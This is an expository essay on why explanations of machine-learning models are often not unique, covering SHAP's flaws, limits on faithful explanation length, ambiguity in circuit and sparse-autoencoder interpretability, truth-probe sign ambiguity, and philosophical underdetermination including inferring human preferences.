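Networks that compute the same function can divide the bias contribution differently among their parts. In the two-unit network for f2 above, the output bias contributes −1 and each hidden unit's bias contributes 1. The same function also equals 1 − x − 4·max(0, 1/4 − x) + 4·max(0, −1/4 − x). In a network that computes it this way, the output bias contributes 1 and the hidden units contribute nothing. The total depends only on the function, but dividing it among the parts involves the separate problem of identifying internal mechanisms.

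Fokkema and colleagues (2023) prove that in general no single attribution method can both provide recourse, by indicating useful changes to the input, and be robust, meaning that a small change in the input never causes a large change in the attributions. Suppose a model approves applicants whose x is at least 0.6 or at most −0.6, and applicants can change x by up to 0.7. An applicant at 0.5 must raise x, one at −0.5 must lower it, and one at 0 can do either. If a positive attribution means "raise" and a negative one means "lower", an attribution that varies continuously must be zero somewhere between −0.5 and 0.5. At that point it indicates no direction, although at least one would work. Fokkema and colleagues suggest returning a set of attributions instead, which in this example could include both directions.

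### When SHAP credits an irrelevant feature

In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) compare SHAP with a logical definition of relevance. A set of features is sufficient for a prediction if fixing them at their current values guarantees that prediction, whatever values the other features take. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one sufficient set that would stop being sufficient if any feature were removed, and irrelevant otherwise. They ask whether SHAP can give an irrelevant feature a non-zero attribution, rank it above a relevant one, or give a relevant feature zero.

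*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) reports that Boolean functions with no more than four variables are enough to reveal problems with Shapley values, such as a non-zero attribution for an irrelevant feature. For example, take the function of three yes-or-no features that returns 1 if x3 = 1 and x1 = x2, and 0 otherwise. At (1, 0, 1), x1 and x2 differ, so the output is 0 whatever the value of x3, which makes x3 irrelevant. If all eight inputs are equally probable, SHAP still gives x3 an attribution of 1/6.

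With numerical outputs, two features are enough to reverse the ranking completely. Suppose x1 and x2 are independent and each is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The output is 1 whenever x1 = 1. When x1 = 0, the output is 4 if x2 = 0 and 0 if x2 = 1. At (1, 1), x1 = 1 guarantees the output 1, so x1 is relevant and x2 is not.

If SHAP reveals x1 first, the expected output falls from the average of 1.5 to 1, and revealing x2 changes nothing further. If it reveals x2 first, the expected output falls from 1.5 to 0.5, and revealing x1 then raises it to 1. SHAP averages each feature's changes over the two orders, so x1 gets an attribution of 0 and x2 gets −0.5, even though x1 determines the prediction and x2 is irrelevant to it.

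Approximation error can't explain this result, because these values are exact. The features are also independent, so the two usual ways to fill in unknown features give the same answer. One could still dispute whether attributions ought to match logical relevance. *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (2023) argues that if Shapley values measured relative importance correctly, they would be closely connected to the sets of features that explain a prediction.

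SHAP assigns each feature a share of the difference between this prediction and the average prediction. It is not defined to identify features that are sufficient for the prediction. The attribution of 0 for x1 is correct as an average of two opposite changes, but it would mislead someone who wants to know which feature guarantees the prediction.

### The length of a complete explanation

A copy of a model's code determines everything the model does, so none of these ambiguities about its outputs would remain. But the code may be too long for anyone to understand. In *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, Suzuki and Wang (2026) prove a lower limit on the length of any completely faithful explanation, meaning one from which a fixed program can compute the model's output probabilities to any desired precision.

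Their result uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. It also uses the model's logarithmic perplexity, which here can be read as the number of bits needed to encode the true output with the model's probabilities. Apart from comparatively small terms, the inequality is

explanation length + expected logarithmic perplexity ≥ expected complexity of the true output, given the input.

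This is because the explanation and the encoded output together are enough to reconstruct the true output, so their combined length can't be much less than that of the shortest program that produces it. For example, suppose a task is to answer a fixed list of 1,000 yes-or-no questions whose answers follow no pattern. The complexity of the answers is then about 1,000 bits. If a model assigns a 90% probability to one answer for each question, and about 90% of those answers are right, encoding the true answers takes about 469 bits. A complete explanation of the model must therefore have at least about 531 bits. A model that answers every question correctly with near certainty needs an explanation of about 1,000 bits.

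Suzuki and Wang conclude that a model can't perform well in a complex environment and also have an explanation that is both interpretable and completely faithful. They assume that an explanation can be interpretable only if it is short, since people can read and remember only a limited amount. Unlike the results about attributions, this one covers every form of explanation. It also doesn't depend on having to choose between competing explanations, because even a unique explanation can be too long.

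How restrictive the limit is depends on what counts as one task. The complexity of a single answer is at most about the length of that answer, so the inequality never requires an explanation much longer than the answer itself. The limit becomes restrictive only when the task covers many answers that share no simple pattern. Randomness in the environment doesn't lengthen the explanation. If the true outputs are 1,000 fair coin tosses, their complexity is about 1,000 bits, but the logarithmic perplexity of the best model is also about 1,000 bits, and a very short explanation can describe that model completely.

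Suzuki and Wang recommend explaining only the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for an application. The inequality permits this, because a partial explanation doesn't have to reproduce every output. For instance, "the model never approves a loan above 50,000 euros" is short and could be exactly true of a model with billions of parameters. Someone who wants to borrow 60,000 euros can learn from this statement that the model won't approve the loan, even though it leaves most of the model's behaviour unexplained.

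## Can looking inside a network settle which mechanism it uses?

Two networks can compute the same function in different ways, and someone who sees only inputs and outputs can't tell them apart. The two networks for f2 above are an example:

- Network A: −1 − x + 4·max(0, x + 1/4) − 4·max(0, x − 1/4)
- Network B: 1 − x − 4·max(0, 1/4 − x) + 4·max(0, −1/4 − x)

At x = 0.5, the hidden units of network A have the values 0.75 and 0.25, while both hidden units of network B are zero. Anyone who can read the activations can therefore tell the two networks apart.

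In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe mechanistic interpretability as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour, and ask whether such knowledge makes AI systems safer. Researchers in the field look for a simpler algorithm that the network carries out, because the full list of weights is too long to serve as an explanation. More than one algorithm may fit the same weights.

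### Differences that don't matter

Some changes to a network's parameters leave both its function and its mechanism intact. If an engineer swaps the two hidden units of network A, along with their connections, each unit still computes the same thing in a different position.

Network A uses ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Doubling the first unit's input weight and bias gives max(0, 2x + 1/2), twice the old value, so halving the output weight from 4 to 2 restores the original function. Any positive factor works in place of 2. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, mention both symmetries because they complicate comparisons between networks, which can have very different weights and still be the same apart from the order and scale of their units.

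Networks A and B differ by more than a reordering or positive rescaling of their units, because the units are active on opposite sides of the same thresholds.

### Finding a circuit and then interpreting it

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, investigated whether the field's tests identify a single explanation. They define an explanation as an algorithm together with the place in the network where it runs. Researchers can start with the place, by looking for a circuit (a part of the network that reproduces the behaviour by itself) and then working out what its neurons compute. Or they can start with a candidate algorithm and search the network for neurons that hold its intermediate values.

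Méloux and colleagues used very small networks so that they could test both strategies exhaustively. Their main example has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output. They trained it to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of the two inputs is true. They then ran every possible circuit with all other neurons and connections removed, and 85 circuits made no errors.

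For each of these circuits, the researchers tried to read every neuron as a logic gate. A reading is valid if some cut-off on the neuron's activation separates the inputs as the gate requires. The circuits had 45,543 valid readings in total, an average of 535.8 per circuit.

Another XOR network of the same size had 59 perfect circuits with 114,230 readings. Méloux and colleagues list all 24 readings of one of these circuits. Some of the ambiguity comes from a neuron in the first hidden layer that has three levels of activation, depending on how many inputs are true.

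| Inputs | Activation | Above −0.003? | Above 0.321? |
|---|---|---|---|
| both false | above 0.321 | yes | yes |
| one true | between −0.003 and 0.321 | yes | no |
| both true | below −0.003 | no | no |

The neuron computes NAND ("not both") with the lower cut-off and NOR ("neither") with the higher one. The other neuron in the circuit's first hidden layer has the same three levels, so one can read the first as NAND and the second as NOR, or the reverse. The 24 readings form 12 pairs that differ in this way. Allowing three values per neuron would make it unnecessary to choose between the readings in each pair, so part of the ambiguity comes from the decision to describe every neuron with a two-valued gate.

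Other readings differ only in states the network never reaches by itself. Call the two neurons in the circuit's second hidden layer C and D. In one reading, the output is true whenever C is low. In another, the output is true only when C is low and D is high. None of the four inputs makes both C and D low, so the two readings agree on every input. An experimenter could distinguish the readings by forcing both neurons low and observing the output.

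The number of circuits can also exaggerate how much the explanations differ. If a circuit works and ten other connections never affect its answers, including or omitting each connection gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 perfect circuits. Méloux and colleagues treat explanations as incompatible if they propose different algorithms or put the same algorithm in different places. By this standard, all 1,024 circuits are incompatible, although they share the connections that produce the answers.

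### Testing an algorithm by changing activations

The strategy that begins with an algorithm uses a stricter test that compares how the algorithm and the network respond to the same intervention. Suppose the proposed algorithm for XOR computes P ("at least one input is true") and Q ("the inputs are not both true"), then returns true if P and Q are both true. A researcher claims that certain neurons hold the value of P.

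To test this claim, the researcher runs the network on the inputs (0, 1), where P is true, and records the activations of those neurons. The researcher then runs the network on (0, 0) but overwrites the same neurons with the recorded values. In the algorithm, changing P from false to true on (0, 0) changes the answer from false to true, because Q is already true. If the neurons play the role of P, the network's answer should change too.

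Four possible inputs give 16 such pairs. The interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of pairs for which the network gives the same answer as the algorithm. A neuron whose activation correlates with P but doesn't influence the output will fail some of these comparisons.

Several explanations can still get a perfect score. In their main XOR network, Méloux and colleagues tried only two algorithms and found 159 perfect placements, with at least one for each algorithm. In the other network, they tried all 56 XOR formulas up to a certain depth, and four had perfect placements.

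The ambiguity grew quickly with network size. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of placements rose from 8 to 3,700. These figures exclude networks for which they found no valid explanation. No network had exactly one circuit reading, and fewer than 2% had exactly one placement. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the ambiguity, but only up to about four gates.

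Exhaustive searches are impossible in large networks, but Méloux and colleagues also trained a somewhat larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones and searched only its small final layers. They found 3,209 perfect circuits there. Each can be combined with the complete earlier layers to form a perfect circuit for the whole network, so it has at least that many. They acknowledge that such networks differ greatly from large language models, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger networks needs to show why.

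### Flexible maps make almost any algorithm fit

Large networks often spread a variable over many neurons, so researchers usually train an alignment map, a reversible function that converts a layer's activations into new coordinates, some of which are supposed to hold the algorithm's variables. They intervene on these coordinates and convert the result back into activations. Most studies allow only linear maps, which in practice means rotating the coordinate system.

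Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without such a restriction, almost any algorithm for a task fits almost any network that solves it. They make five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- The activations at every layer still determine the input.
- At every layer, some activations lead to each possible output.
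- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, for all the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

The second and third assumptions explain why the result is possible. Because the activations determine the input, a sufficiently flexible map can recover the input, calculate the algorithm's variable from it and store the value in a coordinate. After an intervention, the map can convert the coordinates into activations that make the later layers produce the required answer. The map is then carrying out the algorithm itself, using the network only as a source of information.

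The theorem shows only that a suitable map exists, so Sutter and colleagues also tried to learn such maps. One task used sentences such as "Anna and Ben went to the shop, and Ben gave a drink to", which should continue with "Anna". The proposed algorithm determines the order in which the names appear, then picks the name accordingly. Of the Pythia language models they tested, only those with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned this task. With a non-linear map, however, the algorithm achieved perfect interchange-intervention accuracy even on untrained models with random weights. The theorem doesn't cover these models, because they don't solve the task.

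Linear maps, by contrast, came close to a perfect score on the 410-million-parameter model only at the end of training, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's own progress on the task. Sutter and colleagues are inclined to take this as support for linear representations, but say they can't justify the intuition formally. The linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model did, so they may also have learned part of the task themselves.

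Non-linear maps did have limits. On a task about whether pairs of vectors are equal, one algorithm stayed near 50% with every kind of map, possibly because even the non-linear map was not flexible enough. In the task with names, the learned map worked on new sentences but failed on names that were not in its training data. Testing with new names can therefore reveal that a map has memorized its examples.

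Findings in this kind of research thus depend heavily on the restriction to linear maps, which needs its own justification. The restriction also doesn't guarantee a unique answer. Méloux and colleagues found their placements without any learned map, using only groups of neurons with cut-offs on their activations.

### Sparse autoencoders with different seeds

Individual neurons often respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the neurons' activations as combinations of a few "features" from a large dictionary. Many of these features have a simple description, such as "percentage signs after numbers". Some researchers hope that the dictionary lists the features the original network really uses.

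Paulo and Belrose tested this hope by training autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. In their main experiment, they trained two autoencoders, each with 32,768 features, on the same activations from a 160-million-parameter Pythia model, in the same order. The order of an autoencoder's features is arbitrary, so they used an algorithm that finds the best overall one-to-one matching between the two sets of features.

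Each autoencoder uses one direction to detect a feature in the activations and another to reconstruct the activations from it. Paulo and Belrose counted a feature as shared if both directions matched it to the same feature in the other autoencoder, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 for each. That threshold is far above chance, since two random directions in this model's 768-dimensional layers typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.04. The two autoencoders shared only 42% of their features. In Llama 3 8B, two autoencoders with 131,000 features shared only 30%.

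Adding seeds reduced the number of unmatched features slowly. With nine autoencoders for the Pythia model, about 35% of the features in each still had no match in any of the others. Many of these were uninterpretable, but some had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while its closest counterpart in a second autoencoder responded to characters inside longer words. Someone who trained only the second autoencoder would have missed the legal feature.

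Agreement fell with larger dictionaries and rose with longer training. Autoencoders that penalize the total size of their feature values were more stable than the newer type, which keeps a fixed number of features active. Earlier studies, which used smaller dictionaries of the older type, had found more than 90% agreement for GPT-2.

Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement to the training loss, which has many local optima. All the autoencoders were applied to the same fixed network, so the differences came from the analysis. A feature that appears in every dictionary is a more reliable finding than one found in only one, but this doesn't prove that the network uses it, because all the autoencoders could be biased toward features that make reconstruction easier.

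### Which end of a truth probe is "true"?

A probe is a small classifier that reads some property from a network's activations. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to find a language model's representation of truth without telling the probe which statements are true. Their method turns each yes-or-no question into two statements, one answering "Yes" and the other "No". The probe assigns them the probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ of being true. Training minimizes the average of

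(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term requires the two probabilities to add up to 1, because exactly one of the statements is true. The second term rewards confidence, since a probe could otherwise satisfy the first by always outputting 0.5.

Replacing each probability p with 1 − p swaps "true" and "false". For a linear probe, this only requires reversing the signs of its weights and bias. The first term of the loss never changes. If p⁺ and p⁻ add up to 1, as in (0.9, 0.1), the swap turns them into (0.1, 0.9) and the second term stays the same too. The loss therefore doesn't determine which end of the probe means "true". An equivariant rule that used only this loss would have to report both possibilities or choose one at random.

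If the probabilities don't add to exactly 1, the exchange can change the loss. For example, (0.9, 0.2) has a loss of 0.05 and its reversal, (0.1, 0.8), has a loss of 0.02. But which of the two has the lower loss depends only on whether the sum is above or below 1, which has nothing to do with truth.

Burns and colleagues avoided the problem in their evaluation by scoring both labellings against the correct answers and reporting the better score. Average accuracy across five models was 71.2%, compared with 67.2% for the models' own calibrated answers. Choosing the better labelling gives little advantage to a probe that guesses at random, which would score about 52% on average on 400 questions. But a probe that was right only 29% of the time would also be reported as 71% accurate, so the evaluation uses the correct answers to choose between the labellings, which the training method cannot do.

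Later work does the same openly. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) calls the problem "sign ambiguity" and reverses any probe that does worse than chance on a labelled validation set. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) also uses accuracy on labelled questions to choose the direction. Few labels are needed: if a probe is right 80% of the time under the correct labelling, the majority result on nine independent labelled questions picks that labelling about 98% of the time.

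Burns and colleagues also propose a solution that needs no labels. Suppose the probe places two statements at opposite ends. One of them must be false, so the combined statement "both are true" must also be false. The end where the probe places the combined statement is therefore the false end. Conjunctions break the symmetry because swapping "true" and "false" turns "and" into "or". The proposal assumes that the model represents the truth of combined statements and that the probe can read it.

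Finding the right direction still leaves other ambiguities. A probe that detects which of two answers most people believe would have just as low a loss, because majority opinion also favours one statement in each pair. Labelled questions can separate truth from popular opinion only if most people get some of them wrong.

*LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) distinguishes two meanings of "truth direction": the direction that best separates true statements from false ones, and the direction in which an activation must move to go from representing a true statement to representing a false one, or the reverse. Suppose that true statements raise the first of two coordinates by 1 and leave the second unchanged, and that the noise in each coordinate has variance 1, with a correlation of 0.9 between them. An experimenter who wants to change how the model treats a statement should move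 the activation along the first coordinate. The best classifier also subtracts 0.9 times the second coordinate, which is a suppressor variable, so the two directions are 42 degrees apart.

### Different circuits for one mechanism

Finding several circuits doesn't show that a network has several mechanisms. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) examined this with a copying task, in which a model given a sequence such as "A B C D … A B C" has to continue with "D". They built five versions of the task. Four used tokens (words or word fragments) from different frequency bands, ranging from common to rare, and the fifth mixed them. To find circuits, they used an automated method that removes connections with little effect on the output. Three runs for each version in each of five Pythia models produced 75 circuits.

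The circuits for different bands contained different connections, and those for rare tokens were larger, but these differences do not show that the model copies rare tokens by a separate mechanism. Connections found with only one band also improved performance on the others. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most bands were enough to recover at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Exchanging internal activations between bands also did little harm to the model's performance. Even repeated runs on the same band gave different circuits, so Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend keeping only the connections that appear in most runs.

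Common evaluation methods can hide the problem. Many studies test a circuit by keeping every outgoing connection of each selected component, including connections that the search removed. This raised measured accuracy by up to 85 percentage points over a test that kept only the selected connections.

A negative result like this could mean the tests are too weak to detect separate mechanisms. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore trained small transformers on a task with two rules, one for copying from the prompt and one for recalling a memorized answer. In six models that demonstrably used different components for the two rules, the same tests detected the difference. For the copying task, the smallest advantage the tests could reliably detect was about 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. The tests also couldn't detect specialization within a component or at particular positions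 in the text.

There is therefore good evidence for a single mechanism in this copying task, and a smaller experiment on subject–verb agreement supports the same conclusion. This evidence weakens the argument that relies only on the number of circuits. It doesn't settle which of the hundreds of interpretations that Méloux and colleagues found for an average circuit is correct, because those interpretations disagree about what the same neurons compute.

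### Interpretability as statistical inference

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a neuroscience experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found "significant" brain activity because it tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests.

The paper reports a similar result for BERT with random weights. An uncorrected analysis of its activations on 300 film-review sentences found correlations with sentiment, and a simple probe predicted the sentiment better than chance. Correcting for multiple tests is enough to remove the correlations. Other effects are harder to rule out, according to the paper, because they are large compared with chance but no larger than in a random network.

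One proposal is to treat explanations as statistical estimates. Researchers would state which questions an explanation should answer, which kinds of explanation they allow and how they measure errors. They would also report uncertainty and run the same analysis on a suitable comparison network, such as one with random weights. This comparison undermines the perfect scores of the non-linear alignment maps, since a random network gets them too. But it can't show which of two explanations is correct if both fit the trained network much better than the random one.

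The paper distinguishes two causes of this remaining ambiguity. With underspecification, the evidence fits several explanations, and limiting which explanations are allowed can help. With overdetermination, the network contains several mechanisms that are each enough to produce the behaviour. Suppose a network computes XOR in two separate places and answers "true" if either result is true. Removing one of these parts doesn't change the network's answers, and a search for circuits can return either part. Even someone who knew every detail of the network couldn't say which of the two is the mechanism it uses, because it has both. Further interventions, such as removing both parts together, can reveal the overdetermination.

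In *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) recommend matching each claim to the type of evidence behind it. Suppose activations in some layer predict whether a language model will refuse a request. This doesn't show that the activations cause the refusal, since an earlier layer might influence both. If changing the activations also changes how often the model refuses, the layer has a causal effect on refusal for the tested prompts. The experiment still doesn't show that the layer contains *the* refusal mechanism or that the effect will carry over to new attacks. A claim about what would have happened on one particular prompt needs even stronger evidence.

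Joshi and colleagues also ask researchers to state which explanations their evidence can't distinguish. Some methods provably recover a network's underlying variables except for their order and scale, which is the same harmless ambiguity as with hidden units. The proofs require sufficiently varied data. If sentiment and topic always change together in the examples, no analysis of those examples can recover them as separate variables. New examples in which only one changes could separate them.

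### Does a useful explanation have to be unique?

Méloux and colleagues note that physicists use both Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions. Interpretability researchers could likewise accept several explanations if each helps them predict or control the network. Paulo and Belrose take this view of sparse autoencoders, describing a dictionary as a useful way to divide up the activations rather than a complete list of the features the model uses. Barez and colleagues list this pragmatic approach as one of six orientations in the field, another being the aim of understanding networks completely.

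Researchers who want a unique explanation need stricter criteria than the current ones. Méloux and colleagues found that choosing the simplest or sparsest candidates still left more than one explanation in their experiments, and they doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject an explanation in favor of a different one. They suggest requiring an explanation to account for all of the network's internal states and to give a causal justification for any component it leaves out.

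How much uniqueness matters depends on what the explanation is for. In the network that computes XOR twice, an engineer can predict the output from either part, as long as both keep working. An engineer who wants to remove the behaviour has to find both parts, because the network will still compute XOR if they delete only one.

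## What can justify choosing one explanation when the data do not?

An engineer who only wants to predict a network's output can use any explanation that predicts it well, but someone who wants to know which explanation is true needs a reason that the data do not supply. Philosophers of science have long debated what could count as such a reason, and they call the problem underdetermination. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* introduces it with a shopper who spent $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each. That total is consistent with several combinations, such as one orange and eight apples or two oranges and six apples. It does rule out six oranges, and it implies that the number of apples is even.

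### Duhem, Quine and their critics

The French physicist Pierre Duhem described two forms of the problem in the early twentieth century. In holist underdetermination, a prediction fails but the evidence doesn't show which assumption is wrong, because the prediction depended on many. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, astronomers kept Newton's theory and gave up the assumption that there were only seven planets, which led them to discover Neptune in 1846. They tried the same approach with Mercury, but the planet they postulated, Vulcan, doesn't exist. Einstein's general theory of relativity later explained Mercury's orbit.

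In contrastive underdetermination, several theories account for the same evidence. Duhem discussed an experiment by Léon Foucault showing that light travels more slowly in water than in air, contrary to the theory that light consists of particles. Even if this result had refuted the particle theory, Duhem argued, it would not have proved that light is a wave, because light might be something nobody had yet imagined.

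In 1951 the philosopher W. V. O. Quine extended the holist argument to all knowledge, arguing that people can keep any belief, whatever the evidence, if they change enough of their other beliefs. Laudan (1990), in *Demystifying Underdetermination*, agrees that people can do this but objects that it is not always reasonable. He also distinguishes the nonuniqueness thesis, that every theory has at least one rival that the evidence supports equally well, from the egalitarian thesis, that the evidence supports every theory as well as any of its rivals.

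Non-identifiability leaves an analyst with several explanations, but it doesn't make every explanation equally good. In the regression example, if x1 and x2 are always equal, the coefficients (2, 0) fit exactly as well as (1, 1), but (1.5, 1.5) doubles the expected squared error.

Laudan relies on rules of good reasoning to narrow the options further. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Quine counted such rules among the beliefs people may revise, so Laudan can't simply assume them when arguing against Quine. Causal analysts face a smaller version of this dispute. If they assume that the noise is non-normal, they can determine the direction of a causal arrow, but the result is only as credible as that assumption.

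Laudan and Jarrett Leplin gave two further replies in 1991. First, theories may be equivalent only for the time being, because new instruments and background knowledge can lead to different predictions. Second, evidence for a theory can come from outside its own predictions. For example, suppose an analyst has data on the altitude and average temperature of many towns, and the joint distribution fits both causal directions equally well. Physicists have separately tested how air cools as it rises and expands, and no known process would raise a town by heating it. This knowledge supports the view that altitude affects temperature, rather than the reverse.

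Critics of the first reply noted that a theory may always have some equivalent rival, even if the rival changes. The second reply is more useful in practice, but it helps only when relevant knowledge exists.

### Which kind of underdetermination is it?

Most ambiguities in machine learning are contrastive, but some are more permanent than others. At a correlation of 0.99, more observations would eventually separate (1, 1) from (1.5, 0.5). With normal variables, no amount of observational data can separate X→Y from Y→X, but an intervention can. f1 and f2 are ambiguous only to an auditor who sees an attribution and can't query the model. The network that computes XOR twice is instead a case of overdetermination.

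Holist underdetermination arises when a test fails. If a proposed algorithm has low interchange-intervention accuracy, the algorithm may be wrong, or the researcher may have looked in the wrong layer or used too restrictive an alignment map.

Some philosophers, including Philip Kitcher, see no reason to doubt a theory until someone produces a serious rival. This reply is strong in most sciences, where convincing examples of equivalent theories are rare, but in machine learning rivals are often easy to produce. In the regression example, exchanging two columns of the model's input is enough to produce one.

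Another reply is that supposed rivals may be the same theory in different words. *The Empirical Under-determination Argument Against Scientific Realism for Dual Theories* (2021) says that underdetermination requires theories that agree on the empirical facts but are not logically equivalent. Two networks that differ only in the order of their hidden units fail this requirement, so there is no need to choose between them. *Underdetermination, realism and empirical equivalence* goes further and defends a version of realism on which any two empirically equivalent theories are cognitively indistinguishable. Even on that view, X→Y and Y→X are different hypotheses, because they predict different results when an experimenter sets X.

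Nearly equivalent hypotheses can't be the same theory either, because their predictions differ. *Permanent Underdetermination from Approximate Empirical Equivalence in Field Theory* (2016) makes this point about physical theories whose predictions differ too little for any realistic test to detect. The regression example is close to this situation when the correlation is 0.9999.

### Simplicity depends on the language

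A common proposal is to choose the simplest hypothesis, meaning the one with the shortest description. Suppose that x1 and x2 are always equal and an analyst wants to choose between (2, 0) and (1, 1) by this rule. The analyst could use either of two small languages. Both describe a model by listing its non-zero terms, using 10 bits for each. Language A has words for the two readings, x1 and x2. Language B has words for their sum, s = x1 + x2, and their difference, d = x1 − x2.

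| Model | Description in A | Length in A | Description in B | Length in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 2·x1 | 10 bits | s + d | 20 bits |
| (1, 1) | x1 + x2 | 20 bits | s | 10 bits |

Language A is natural for someone who thinks about two separate instruments, and language B is natural for someone who thinks about a signal and the disagreement between the instruments. One standard way to turn simplicity into probability is to halve a hypothesis's prior probability for every extra bit in its description. This rule makes (2, 0) 1,024 times as probable as (1, 1) under language A and reverses the ratio under language B.

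Kolmogorov complexity was meant to reduce this dependence by measuring the length of programs in a general-purpose language. Any such language can run a translator for any other, so by the invariance theorem, an object's complexities in two of them differ by at most a constant that doesn't depend on the object. If the constant is 100 bits, a hypothesis that is more than 200 bits shorter than its rival in one language is also shorter in the other, but if it is only 10 bits shorter, the order may reverse. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) add in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that the constant can be arbitrarily large, and that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable.

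If data can separate the hypotheses, a fixed constant matters less as observations accumulate. At a correlation of 0.99, if either (1, 1) or (2, 0) is the true model, each observation provides on average about 0.014 bits of evidence for it. About 700 observations therefore offset a 10-bit preference for the wrong model, and users of the two languages will eventually agree. At a correlation of 1, observations provide no evidence either way, so the two users will disagree by the same amount even after a million observations.

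### Equal probabilities depend on the description

An analyst with no reason to prefer any candidate might give them all the same probability. This is the principle of indifference. In 1889 the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand showed that it can give conflicting answers to one question. He asked for the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in it. The answer depends on what one treats as equally probable:

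- the positions of the chord's two endpoints on the circle: 1/3
- the chord's distance from the centre: 1/2
- the position of the chord's midpoint within the circle: 1/4

In 1973, the physicist E. T. Jaynes proposed a solution. He argued that the answer shouldn't depend on the circle's size or position, which aren't given in the question, and this requirement leads to 1/2. Jaynes used symmetry to choose among the descriptions, but symmetry doesn't always narrow them to one.

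Symmetry can leave many probability assignments open, as it does for the three equivalent causal graphs with the structure X–Y–Z: the chains X→Y→Z and X←Y←Z, and the fork X←Y→Z. If the three graphs are equally probable, Y affects Z with probability 2/3. But an analyst could instead treat all six orders in which the variables might arise as equally probable. Two of these orders put Y last and would produce a collider, which the data exclude. Of the other four, two give the fork and one gives each chain, so Y affects Z with probability 3/4. Both calculations respect the symmetry between X and Z, which makes the two chains equally probable but doesn't determine the probability of the fork.

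Indifference is therefore best supported within an orbit, and only if the analyst knows nothing that distinguishes its members. A probability of 1/2 then describes a known process if someone assigned the labels by tossing a coin. Otherwise it only expresses ignorance, and a decision that depends on it needs a further defence, such as the worst-case argument for equivariant rules.

### Do explanatory virtues track truth?

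Explanatory virtues are qualities that make a theory attractive apart from its fit to the data. Quine's list included simplicity, familiarity, scope and fecundity, and he also thought people prefer to change as few of their beliefs as possible. These virtues are reasons to believe a theory if theories that have them are more often true, but if they only make theories easier to use, they justify choosing the theory as a tool.

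*Evaluating Explanations* (2025), which applies explanatory virtues to mechanistic interpretability, cites Richard Swinburne's argument that simplicity can be evidence of truth. Laudan and Leplin's second reply similarly supports unification, because evidence for a broader, well-tested theory is also evidence for a hypothesis that follows from it. A proposed circuit likewise becomes more credible if interventions have confirmed the same circuit in several related networks.

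Quine called the virtues pragmatic, but he thought that responding to evidence consists in following them. Bas van Fraassen separated the virtues from evidence more sharply. He held that science aims only at theories that are right about everything observable, and a theory can meet that aim even if it has an equivalent rival. Most philosophers of science find this view too cautious, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Van Fraassen's view is reasonable for someone who only needs predictions, but it doesn't help a doctor who has only observational data and must know what a treatment will do.

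In machine learning, simpler models often predict new data better, but this doesn't justify choosing the simpler of two observationally equivalent hypotheses, because both predict new data of the same kind equally well. The relevant track record would consist of cases in which another kind of evidence later showed which hypothesis was true. If experiments had confirmed the simpler of two equivalent causal graphs in 80 out of 100 comparable cases, an analyst could reasonably give the simpler graph a probability of about 80% in the next case. For mechanisms inside networks, researchers would first have to agree on how to measure simplicity, which *Evaluating Explanations* describes as an open question.

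### What does a person want?

Armstrong and Mindermann study a case in which simplicity fails to justify choosing one explanation, and the choice has serious consequences. Inverse reinforcement learning is meant to infer a person's reward function, a numerical description of what they want, from their behaviour. But people make systematic mistakes, so the same behaviour can reflect different combinations of wants and mistakes.

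They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns any reward function into a policy, a rule that specifies an action for every situation. A pair (p, R) fits the observed policy π if p(R) = π. Suppose that someone takes an umbrella when it rains and leaves it at home when it is sunny. Let R be 1 for each of these choices and 0 for the alternatives. Three pairs fit:

| Reading | Reward | Planner |
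|---|---|---|
| rational | R | picks the action with the highest reward |
| anti-rational | −R | picks the action with the lowest reward |
| indifferent | 0 for every action | always produces this policy, whatever the reward |

When it rains, an assistant that accepts the rational reading will hand over the umbrella, while one that accepts the anti-rational reading will hide it.

The reversal works for any planner, including one with realistic biases. Armstrong and Mindermann define the planner −p by the rule (−p)(R) = p(−R). Then (−p)(−R) = p(R) = π, so reversing both the planner and the reward leaves the policy π unchanged. More generally, any reward function fits any policy, because some planner maps that reward to that policy. This is true even if we know exactly what the person would do in every situation, so more observations can't help.

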